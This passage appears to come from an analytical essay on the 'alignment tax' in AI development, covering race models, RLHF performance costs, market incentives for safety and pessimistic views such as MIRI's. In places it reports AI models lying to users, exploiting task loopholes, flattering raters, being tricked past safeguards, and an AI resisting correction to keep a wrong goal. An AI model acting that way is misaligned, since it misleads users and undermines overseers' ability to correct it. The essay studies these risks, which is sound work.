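By the same arithmetic, a developer acting alone would adopt a safe method with an alignment tax of one month's delay only if the method reduced the hazard from its own system by at least 0.083. A rule that applied to all developers could justify the same delay for a method with one thirty-third of that effect. A single developer would adopt that weaker method voluntarily only if researchers cut the delay from a month to about a day.

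The scenario's results differ widely depending on what drives the race.

| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing, with arrival half as important | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three racing, with arrival irrelevant to the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
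| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule without a time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Requiring developers to do more safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe less than one might expect. In the baseline, each developer uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and 50% for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If every developer had to use 25% for safety, the chance would fall only to 53.6%, because they would raise the share for capability research to 75%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%.

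Developers also race faster when safety research becomes more productive. If each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would drop from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed, but only to 66% once developers sped up. For productivity improvements of between 25% and 100%, faster racing cancels 26 to 34% of the reduction in risk. If safety research were twice as productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 44% even after developers sped up.

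These numbers all describe an assumed scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and reflect its judgment. Gan also assumed that racing developers would put half their computing power into capability research, then chose the value of *κ* that produces this result. The model calculates how strong competition would have to be to explain the assumed speed, given the assumed danger, but it can't test whether competition makes real developers race. If a full-speed race carried less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, no value of *κ* would explain that speed.

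Developers in the model don't choose their safety effort either, which weakens the finding about mandatory safety spending. Customers have no effect on a developer's payoff, so developers lose nothing by taking computing power away from them. Once developers put 25% of their computing power into safety and 75% into capability research, none is left for customers. A real company that depends on customer revenue would find it harder to speed up that much. The model also leaves out the tax that most concerns Leike, the loss of customers when a product is made safer.

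In these calculations, whether the prize or the shared danger matters more depends on which is removed first and on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. When that chance is 75%, stopping arrival from affecting who wins the prize would close 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. If each developer already had to count all the hazard from its own system, the same change would close only 39% of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65%. When the assumed chance is 25%, the contest's share is 69% if it is removed first, 20% if it is removed second and 44% on average, so the shared danger accounts for slightly more than half. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard it creates acts as if every benefit of speed were three times as large.

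Both causes would disappear if every developer published its capability findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead and each developer's research would advance everyone's systems. In the model, developers then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Gan treats this as an ideal case, because real companies publish late and keep some research private. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, which would benefit from publication too.

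### More rivals, and how they respond to restraint

The number of developers affects both terms in the hurdle. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Speed raises a company's chance of getting there first, and safety lowers the chance of disaster but delays arrival. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the resulting AI is more dangerous.

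They also identify a critical number of companies, below which companies can expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they race even though they expect to lose. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. If that is right, we can learn little from a developer's own warnings about AI about whether it will accept a costly safe method, because it can believe that the race is a bad bet for everyone, itself included, and still see no benefit in leaving.

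Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but they make it safer when the number of competing companies is below the critical number and more dangerous when it is above. Limits on computing power, which some people propose as a safety measure, could therefore increase the danger if only a few companies are competing.

A year earlier, *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. It models players who compete through an unsafe activity that will destroy all of them if it passes some unknown level. Having a second competitor creates the danger, but further competitors make the players less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. Gan's results suggest how both patterns could occur together. If every additional developer brings its own danger, each may race less hard as the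 number grows, but the total danger still rises in all the cases calculated, from one developer to five. More rivals can therefore make the world less safe without making any one developer less willing to bear the alignment tax.

These models also differ on how rivals react when one company slows down. According to UChicago Harris, competitors should respond to a credible commitment to safer development by slowing down too. In Gan's model, rivals' response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer would have anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. In the baseline it is worth exactly three times as much, so rivals don't respond to a small slowdown. But if one developer almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power,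 and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Gan expects the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 not to slow the race, because it leaves each of them free to choose its speed.

### When shared danger does not restrain anyone

The companies above the critical number know about the danger and race anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* generalizes this by describing a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which companies invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. Making the catastrophe larger doesn't make them hold back, because the company that causes it and its rivals suffer the same loss. They do hold back if liability falls on the company responsible, which turns the shared loss into a private one, or if an arrangement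 to share the prize makes being first less valuable.

This contradicts Fudenberg and Koh's result that developers stop racing once the hazard is high enough. The main difference between the models is how much one developer can achieve by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the most capable system determines the danger, so a leader that slows down makes everyone safer, including itself, at least until its rival catches up. The leader also keeps earning in the meantime. *Strategic Preemption* assumes a large prize for the winner and little for anyone who arrives later. A company that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway gives up the prize by waiting and avoids no danger. Shared danger therefore gives developers a reason to accept an alignment tax only if they think their own restraint will reduce that danger.

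The prize may also be smaller than developers and governments believe. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that competition in AI has no finish line and that a lead brings only modest and temporary rewards. Knowledge leaks through publications, researchers hired by rivals, spying and products that rivals can study. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and disclosed little about how it worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Customers also switch easily between AI products, so the first company to reach the market can't count on keeping its customers.

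If they are right, *κ* and *π* in Gan's hurdle are both low, and developers should accept taxes they would refuse in a race for permanent dominance. Arbel and Tokson discuss counterexamples. Countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, though these technologies depend on factories and practical experience that are hard to copy. The more serious objection is that self-improving AI could turn a short lead into a lasting one. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because returns usually diminish and because hardware and electricity would limit growth, but they accept that a superintelligent system could bring enormous strategic advantages.

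Developers act on the prize they expect, even if they are wrong about its size. With the numbers at the start of this section, a company that wrongly expects a prize of 200 refuses the tax, just as it would if the prize were real. Arbel and Tokson worry that talk of a race can create one, because each country takes the other's investment as proof that the race is real.

### What a lower tax still changes

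People who hold the small-tax view can accept all of this and still argue for lowering the tax. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, both cutoffs are proportional to the tax, 1 − *g*. If faster safety research raised *g* from 0.6 to 0.9, the tax would drop from 40% of a developer's speed to 10%. With the growth rates used earlier, the lower cutoff, the danger at which restraint becomes possible, would fall from 4% to 1% a year, and the upper one from 6% to 1.5%.

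Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety research (a higher *g*) never shrinks the range in which pacing is an equilibrium and never widens the range in which racing is one. Greater danger and greater patience have the same effect. The result for *g* holds even though faster safety research also gives developers less reason to hold back, because it makes racing less dangerous by slowing how quickly a developer that races pulls away from the threshold.

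A very low tax doesn't guarantee restraint. If the hazard rises in proportion to a developer's distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when *g* is almost 1. With a 15% discount rate and the same growth rates, racing remains an equilibrium as long as each year's worth of full-speed development above the threshold adds no more than 0.75 percentage points to the annual hazard. When *g* is almost 1, a developer that paces gives up very little growth but also avoids very little danger.

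Gan's hurdle supports a similar reply. It is the amount of hazard that a safe method must remove for each month of delay. The prize and the hazard externality set the hurdle, and the tax is the number of months of delay. Halving either the hurdle or the tax halves the total hazard that the method must remove, so the view that the prize matters more is partly a claim about which one people can change. The 33-fold difference between racing and a common rule is larger than any reduction in the tax that researchers are likely to achieve quickly, but a common rule needs every developer to take part, and researchers can reduce the tax without that agreement.

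### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual refusal. The two companies competing for a prize of 200 face this dilemma. Many people who think a slowdown is impossible say the United States and China do too. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that countries would find it too easy and too tempting to break out of any treaty. Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build weapons without using them, but that building a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) is the same act as using it. In his view, deterrence would work only if the chance of catastrophe were well above 50%.

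The essay's reply is a simple calculation. Let *W* be the value of winning with a safe AI, −*W* the value of losing to a rival's safe AI, and *D* the loss if the winner's AI escapes control, which happens with probability *q*. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that builds while the other holds back expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. This is worse than 0, so it prefers to hold back as well, whenever *q* is greater than

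$$q^* = \frac{W}{W+D}$$

If a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, *q*\* is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, *q*\* is 1%. Ash's figure of 50% is correct only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

Above *q*\*, the game is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. Each side prefers to cooperate if the other will, so an agreement needs only a way to check compliance, not punishment. But if one side builds, the other does better by building too, because that gives it half the chance of winning instead of none. So the essay shows that a mutual pause could be stable, but not that countries would reach one.

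The result also depends heavily on how leaders compare *D* with *W*. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that the prize could be as large as the loss for someone who hopes to direct the resources of the universe, or who expects a superintelligence to save them from dying of old age. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the essay's model, fear of losing doesn't change *q*\*, because a country that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to fear defeat. Without that trust, fear makes a country less willing to risk being the only one that paused.

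Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a more detailed model of a moratorium on superintelligence. Each of two states either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* here is the winner's advantage over the loser, from 0 to 1. Both states lose *C* in a catastrophe, and *C* can be greater than 1, whereas in the 2013 model a catastrophe could never be worse than complete defeat. Racing also raises a state's capability by 0.15, so the tax on pausing is 0.15. How much this improves the racing state's chance of winning depends on *σ*, a measure of uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build such a system.

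For two equally capable states, a mutual pause is stable if

$$C \ge \frac{W\,(1-e^{-B})}{2 \times 0.15} - 1 \qquad \text{where } B = \frac{0.15}{\sigma}$$

If the winner takes everything and *σ* is 0.1, *C* has to be at least 1.6. A second formula in the paper's appendix shows that a state would pause even though its rival is racing once *C* reaches 8.9. Two equal states therefore both race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and some of these races are prisoner's dilemmas. From 1.6 to 8.9, their game is a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. Above 8.9, both pause without needing any assurance.

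Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, which the paper calls Subversion. Suppose one state has a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the boost from racing. For values of *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses while the other state races. The leader will probably win anyway, so it gains little by cutting corners, while the other state has hardly any chance unless it does. A moratorium can therefore fail because of the weaker state even when the stronger one would keep to it voluntarily.

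This model also allows a direct comparison of the tax with the prize. The figures below follow from the paper's formulas for two equal states.

| Change | Cost of catastrophe at which a mutual pause is stable | Cost at which a state pauses alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage halved | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Boost from racing halved, same risk | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Whether the winner's advantage or the tax matters more depends on the kind of pause. Halving the winner's advantage does more for a mutual pause, while halving the tax does more to persuade a state to pause alone. The tax has a large effect on a lone pause because a state that pauses while its rival races faces the full handicap, and in the model, the chance of winning is very sensitive to small differences in capability.

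Roussel and colleagues think that leaders increasingly see a loss of control as harmful to their own interests, and that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Their evidence includes public statements by researchers, opinion polls and government action since 2023. They cite President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share the results of safety tests, but Arbel and Tokson note that President Trump rescinded it as one of his first acts in office. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. The paper's 15% risk figure is a judgment based on surveys of researchers that asked about different outcomes.

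*Against Racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma without relying on a particular threshold. It concludes that racing is in nobody's self-interest, because every country has better options, above all international cooperation. This goes further than the models do, because below the thresholds in each model, a self-interested developer or state should race.

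Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what rivals can see and do. In Gan's model, three developers each set their research share once and can't respond to one another. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which all three would be better off under a common rule but each would gain by breaking it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two developers that start level at the safety threshold can watch each other and respond immediately. Pacing is then an equilibrium whenever it is better for both of them than racing, so there is no prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma returns if the lag between building an AI model and revealing it is long enough, because a developer can then race in secret before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could therefore benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal progress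 and disclose it before release.

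## The view that safe methods spread because they pay

A developer has reason to adopt a safe method that earns more than the alternative, even without an agreement with its rivals or a fear of catastrophe. Suppose a developer loses 10 units of payoff for every percentage point it falls behind, and gains about 10 for every point it moves ahead. A safe method that improves its product by 2% is then worth about 20 units, and its rivals have to copy the method or lose customers. On the small-tax view, a close race makes developers drop every precaution that lowers their payoff, but the same race makes them adopt a precaution sooner if it raises their payoff.

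Much alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people ask, which customers also want. Businesses also have good reason to avoid a supplier whose system leaks their secrets or insults their clients. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes Amodei, Anthropic's president, as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" In TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, her brother Dario, the chief executive, makes the bolder claim that the way the company competes can start a "race to the top" on safety.

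*Alignment will happen by default*, an optimistic essay, goes further and claims that as developers train models harder, the models get both smarter and better at following the developer's intent. If that continued, the alignment tax on following this intent would fall to zero without anyone trying to lower it. But a developer may not intend to protect people who never buy its product.

### Alignment windfalls

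An alignment windfall is an investment that a company expects to raise its profits within the next 3 to 12 months and to help align far more powerful AI later. The period is short because start-ups release products quickly and adjust them to what sells. They would still regard a safety method that takes five years to become profitable as a tax.

One example is factored cognition, which means splitting a hard task into small steps that people can check. Elicit, a company that sells an AI research assistant, uses this method in its product. Its customers stake their reputations on the answers, so they are paying partly for a process they can inspect. Tools that show how a model reaches its outputs could also benefit developers commercially, because they help engineers find ordinary faults as well as dangerous ones.

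Governments can create windfalls without any change in the technology. If a safe method costs a developer 2 and brings in 1 from customers, it is a tax of 1. A penalty of 3 for skipping the method turns that tax into a windfall of 2. The windfall lasts only as long as the rule, and a rule can be repealed quickly, as happened when President Trump repealed the 2023 order on sharing safety tests.

Public awareness can have a similar effect. For decades Volvo advertised its crumple zones, airbags and side-impact protection, and drivers came to see safety as a reason to buy its cars. AI companies, by contrast, have mostly tried to avoid embarrassment. Investors briefly cut about $100 billion from the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, after an advertisement for its chatbot contained a factual error that anyone could see but that endangered nobody. A reputation for being careful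 can also attract skilled researchers who want to work on safety.

Companies can adopt only the profitable safe methods they know about. A company that finds one has a reason to keep it secret, and researchers outside industry often lack the computing power to look for others. This is an argument for public research into safe methods that might be profitable. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* points out that people dismissed solar and wind power as expensive luxuries for decades, until research, government support and large-scale production made them cheaper than fossil fuels in many regions. The comparison is imperfect because solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, while an AI model that refuses some requests is a different product from one that accepts them.

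### What training on human feedback cost

The main historical example is training on human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT. People write sample answers, and engineers use them to adjust a raw language model. People then rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and engineers train a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model further so that its answers get high scores from the second model.

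*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021), reported the earliest measurements, using a simpler method. The researchers put 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before each request. On two tests of writing code, small models did clearly worse with this text, apparently because it interfered with the task, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size scored slightly lower with the text, although the format of the question affected scores much more. Askell and colleagues cautioned that stronger alignment methods might still reduce performance.

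*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports larger losses from turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100 and are for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters.

| Test | Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | Human feedback alone | Human feedback with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
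| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English translation | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) | No | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
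| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

To reduce the losses, Ouyang and colleagues mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the final training stage, so that each adjustment towards people's preferences came with one that preserved the model's skill at predicting ordinary text. With worked examples in the prompt, this recovered the whole loss on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of the losses on DROP and translation. Without examples, the model regained only 2 of the 14 points it had lost on DROP. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy on their smallest model, a penalty for drifting from the original model, but it failed even at 100 times its usual strength.

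Mixing in the text doubled the training time for that stage. Even so, training the largest InstructGPT took only 1.6% as much computing power as training GPT-3. Leike's estimate of 5 to 20% is higher because it also covers researchers and raters.

Customers also seldom needed the lost skills. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers used its models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. A customer with no interest in safety would probably have chosen InstructGPT.

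Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Anthropic's models to be helpful and avoid harm. Small models had what the researchers called "severe" alignment taxes across a range of language tests. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than the same models without this training when the prompt contained no examples, and equally well when it did. The training also improved the programming ability of models already specialised for code. Bai and colleagues think larger models did better partly because they lose less of what they have learned when they are trained on something new.

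These old results show that a tax can shrink or disappear as models grow and methods improve, but they can't show how large the tax is in the systems that developers sell in 2026.

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, argues that leading developers adopted training on human feedback because they couldn't compete without it, and probably not because they worried about catastrophe. It also cites OpenAI's o1, whose safety score was four times better on a hard test of resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards, and credits the improvement to a technique that rewards each step of a model's reasoning. A commenter replied that you can't tell from OpenAI's public documents whether the company used that technique.

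Both the essay and the early papers mostly compare tuned models with raw ones, but the best less safe alternative is a model trained only to be helpful. Another commenter on the essay doubted that dropping the training against harm would reduce a model's capabilities, and noted that users often complain about refusals. Bai and colleagues found a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. When they trained a scoring model mainly on helpfulness, it picked the less harmful of two answers much less than half the time. Training on both kinds of judgement produced models that were very helpful and much less harmful, and larger scoring models handled the conflict better. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the safer model would win customers from one trained only to help.

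Putting helpfulness first gave customers a model, InstructGPT, that was better than GPT-3 at following instructions, including harmful ones. Ouyang and colleagues rated both models' output with an automatic score for toxic language, where higher is worse. When instructed to write respectfully, InstructGPT scored 0.20 and GPT-3 scored 0.23. Without that instruction, both scored 0.23. When instructed to write biased and offensive text, InstructGPT scored 0.40 and GPT-3 scored 0.29.

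Some protection against harm is profitable. Nathan Labenz, who tested an early version of GPT-4 trained only to be helpful, found it completely amoral. It once suggested targeted assassination as the best way to slow down AI progress, and OpenAI could hardly have sold that version to businesses. So developers can probably recover the cost of enough caution to prevent scandals through sales, but not the cost of going further.

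A method can also improve every product without making safe AI more competitive. If it raises a safe system's score from 80 to 90 and a less safe rival's from 82 to 92, the alignment tax is still 2 points. A reply under the essay limits the claim to methods that inherently improve safety and capability together. Training on human feedback doesn't clearly qualify, because a developer can keep the judgements about helpfulness and leave out the ones about harm.

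### What business customers pay for

Anthropic advertises its caution, so it is the obvious test of whether buyers reward safety. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reported that the company had more than 300,000 business customers and that the number on course to spend over $100,000 annually had grown sevenfold in a year. A manager at the software company Salesforce told him that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Anthropic's model, Claude, was more secure than competing models.

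The market figures are less clear. A survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third, compared with 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. OpenAI disputes those numbers. Figures that Anthropic and OpenAI gave investors put Anthropic ahead in sales to businesses that build on their models, by $3.1 billion to $2.9 billion. None of these figures separates the effect of safety from that of everything else a customer gets.

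Kahn himself says Claude won business customers largely because it did their work better, especially in programming. The design company Figma chose it for the quality of its code, and Microsoft for its handling of spreadsheets and presentations. Anthropic's managers describe safety and reliability as almost the same thing. One of them said that customers essentially ask whether the model does what they told it to do. That supports the idea that instruction-following sells, but provides little evidence about demand for protection against disasters.

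It also weakens the hope of a race to the top. Rivals copy what they think wins customers, and if that is good code, they will work on code. By late 2025 OpenAI and Google had models that beat some versions of Claude on programming tests, and both companies charged considerably less. Kahn wrote that most businesses would pay more at the time for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks, but that this could change as models become closer in performance. Buyers might then choose the safest of several similar models, or the cheapest.

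Consumer products may reward caution even less. Dario Amodei told Kahn that companies selling to the public tend to end up depending on advertising, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive. He has an interest in that argument, since Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. But Anthropic faces commercial pressure too. Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) covers his efforts to balance that pressure against safety, which would be largely unnecessary if every safe method paid for itself.

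### Harm that buyers cannot see

Customers can reward a safe method only if they notice the difference it makes. Suppose that each year a hidden fault causes one business customer in 10,000 to lose $1 million. Removing the fault is then worth an average of $100 a year per customer. But a buyer who asks 300 other customers about the past year has a 97% chance of hearing about no incidents. The faulty system then looks as good as the repaired one, and its developer can make the same promises at a lower price.

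Harm to outsiders is even easier for customers to overlook. Anthropic removes some scientific papers on dangerous viruses from Claude's training data. A bank that uses Claude to write software gains almost nothing from this directly, although the benefit to everyone else could be enormous. Delayed harm is also easy to overlook, because a customer may have switched suppliers long before it appears.

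Training on human feedback can make hidden faults worse because it rewards whatever raters like when they read an answer. InstructGPT's answer to a question about what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin was that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it learned to hedge because they told raters to reward humility. Similarly, if people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, training will produce a model that flatters users by agreeing too often, and customers may like it for that reason. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that this kind of training hides failures of alignment because it only teaches models to avoid actions that people recognise as bad. Others replied that it also stops current models from giving weapon-making instructions to anyone who asks. Both can be true, because a model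 can refuse obviously harmful requests and still have faults that no rater notices.

People who expect the market to reward safety can answer that hidden faults get discovered. In the example above, a developer with 300,000 business customers would cause about 30 incidents and $30 million in losses a year. An insurer that covered all of these customers would see a pattern that no single customer would. It could charge $100 a year less to those who chose the repaired system, so they would see the benefit in their premiums. News of an incident could also warn buyers who weren't affected, and liability could make a developer pay for harm to people who aren't its customers.

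Insurance and liability work best when losses are common enough for insurers to estimate and small enough for companies to pay. Insurers have no claims records for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. Once damages exceed everything a company owns, larger damages add no deterrence because the company cannot pay them. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirated collections, and Kahn wrote that losing the case might have bankrupted it.

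In *Safeguarding the safeguards* (2023), Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that alignment work has commercial value, but recommend that governments and others acting in the public interest specifically support the part that reduces accidents or misuse. Companies already have a reason to fund work that makes their products more useful, so public money makes the most difference where a method prevents harm that customers can't see or don't suffer themselves.

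## The view that safety costs years or cannot yet be bought

A developer that loses 2% of its test score by using a safe method can weigh that loss against the benefits. Some researchers think such figures badly understate how much developers would have to give up for safety, because these methods only make today's systems better behaved and would do little to make a far more capable AI safe.

### Yudkowsky's estimate

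In his 2017 essay on added development time, Yudkowsky compares two projects with the same ideas about how to build advanced AI and similar computing resources. One cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can but is careful enough to keep its chance of producing an aligned AI above 25%. He estimates that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

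If the reckless project takes one year, the careful one takes at least 18 months, and if it takes four years, the careful one takes at least six. When the reckless project takes longer than four years, the minimum delay stays at two years. The estimate is for serial time, meaning steps that have to follow one another, so a developer can't eliminate the delay just by hiring more people.

Some of the delay comes from work people must do in sequence. Programmers shape the AI's behaviour over many rounds, and each change needs more approvals. People must also approve the AI's major actions, so it can't take them faster than people can review them. Before it acts, they question it about what it expects to happen while other programmers inspect its internal reasoning.

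Testing takes longer too, because the careful project tests every component as well as the whole system. If something strange happens, it stops to find out why, whereas a reckless project would try patches until the system seemed to work again.

The careful project also has to give up some fast designs. It can't use a huge, opaque network for a component that its programmers need to understand. It also can't let the AI rewrite large parts of itself, so the programmers must do extra work to produce abilities that the reckless project gets from self-improvement. They don't know in advance which part will fail, so they have to strengthen all of them. Yudkowsky's example is the space shuttle, whose engineers couldn't have protected only the rubber seals that failed, because they didn't know those seals would be the problem.

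Yudkowsky's evidence is mostly analogy. NASA has written nearly faultless code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line, and surgeons probably take at least 50% longer to operate on people than they would to operate on large plants if they could accept killing a tenth of them. These comparisons make a long delay plausible but don't measure it. The NASA figure is for money, and spending can rise a hundredfold without the schedule growing as much. Yudkowsky also pictured engineers assembling an AI from many parts, whereas developers now train one large network. They have fewer parts to write, but by his reasoning they may have to abandon more of the design.

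The estimate covers only the extra time needed for a chance of success above 25%, so a society that insisted on 90% would presumably have to wait longer. It also compares a careful developer with a project that takes no precautions. Real competitors do take some, so a careful developer would fall less far behind them.

### Why a cheaper method would not close the gap

If safety adds two years to development and the leading developer is two months ahead, researchers would have to eliminate 22 of the 24 months, or 92% of the alignment tax, for the leader to adopt safe methods and still finish first. Halving the tax would leave the leader ten months behind. If the lead were six months, researchers would still have to eliminate three-quarters of the tax.

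In the main scenario of Gan's model of three racing developers, a developer acting alone would accept a delay of at most about a year and a half for a method that removed all the danger from its own system, so it would refuse the method if it took two years. Under a rule that applied to all three, a two-year delay would be worthwhile even if it lowered the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 73.5%.

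People who expect a tax of this size therefore tend to propose an agreed halt or slowdown. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. They accept that the agreement would give up some of AI's benefits and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

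Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute who now runs research at the alignment nonprofit Resolution, told Reed (2026) that a shorter, temporary pause of at least a few months could perhaps let developers use algorithms 2 to 10 times slower. By Leike's measure, that is a tax of 100 to 900%. Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years. If a reckless project needed that long, Yudkowsky's formula would add at least 12 to 18 months, which is probably too long for a brief pause to cover.

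Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project proposes a longer slowdown. Its Plan A, which he discussed with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), would replace the race with roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development, partly to give researchers time to solve alignment. That is several times longer than the delay from a two-year tax, but it might not be enough if researchers still lack a method that works.

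### Whether anyone can buy a safe method yet

According to MIRI (2026), the research group that Christiano considered more pessimistic than himself, anyone who builds a superhuman AI with present methods will most likely cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues, who work there, write that "Nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values". They don't discuss what a safe method would cost, but if they are right, there is not yet one for developers to buy or regulators to require.

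MIRI's *The Problem* explains why the group thinks present methods will fail. Engineers adjust a huge network until its behaviour scores well, but they cannot install a particular goal or check that it is there. The network may learn a substitute that matches the intended goal only under familiar conditions. MIRI compares this to human evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

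An AI that competently pursued the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction, because being changed would make it less likely to achieve that goal. Developers can recover from such a failure in a weak system, but MIRI argues that they would have to get a superintelligence right on the first critical attempt, without having seen the problems that appear only at that level. MIRI puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

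MIRI thinks that safer designs probably exist in principle but are a distant hope, so the alignment tax may be finite and still far too high for any company racing today. This differs from the upper limit that markovial and Dakara describe, where aligning a system removes all its performance. After two decades focused mainly on alignment research, MIRI announced in 2024 that such research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and it therefore now works mostly on policy.

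Scher and colleagues support their claim by pointing to easier problems that developers haven't solved. Users can still trick leading models into giving answers developers tried to prevent, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. These failures show that present methods are unreliable, but not that they can't improve, and Scher and colleagues say they don't fully defend the claim. A review at Lawfare similarly objects that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue the case at length, doesn't settle how hard alignment is.

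### False assurance from cheap methods

If no effective method exists, developers may still adopt methods that seem to work. Suppose a developer releases a system only if it believes the chance of disaster is below 5%. It correctly estimates a 10% chance for a new system and holds it back. A cheap training method then makes the system behave well in every test, so the developer lowers its estimate to 2% and releases it. If the method changed only the behaviour that the tests cover, the true chance is still 10%. Adopting the method has therefore raised the chance of disaster from zero to 10%, because the developer would otherwise have held the system back.

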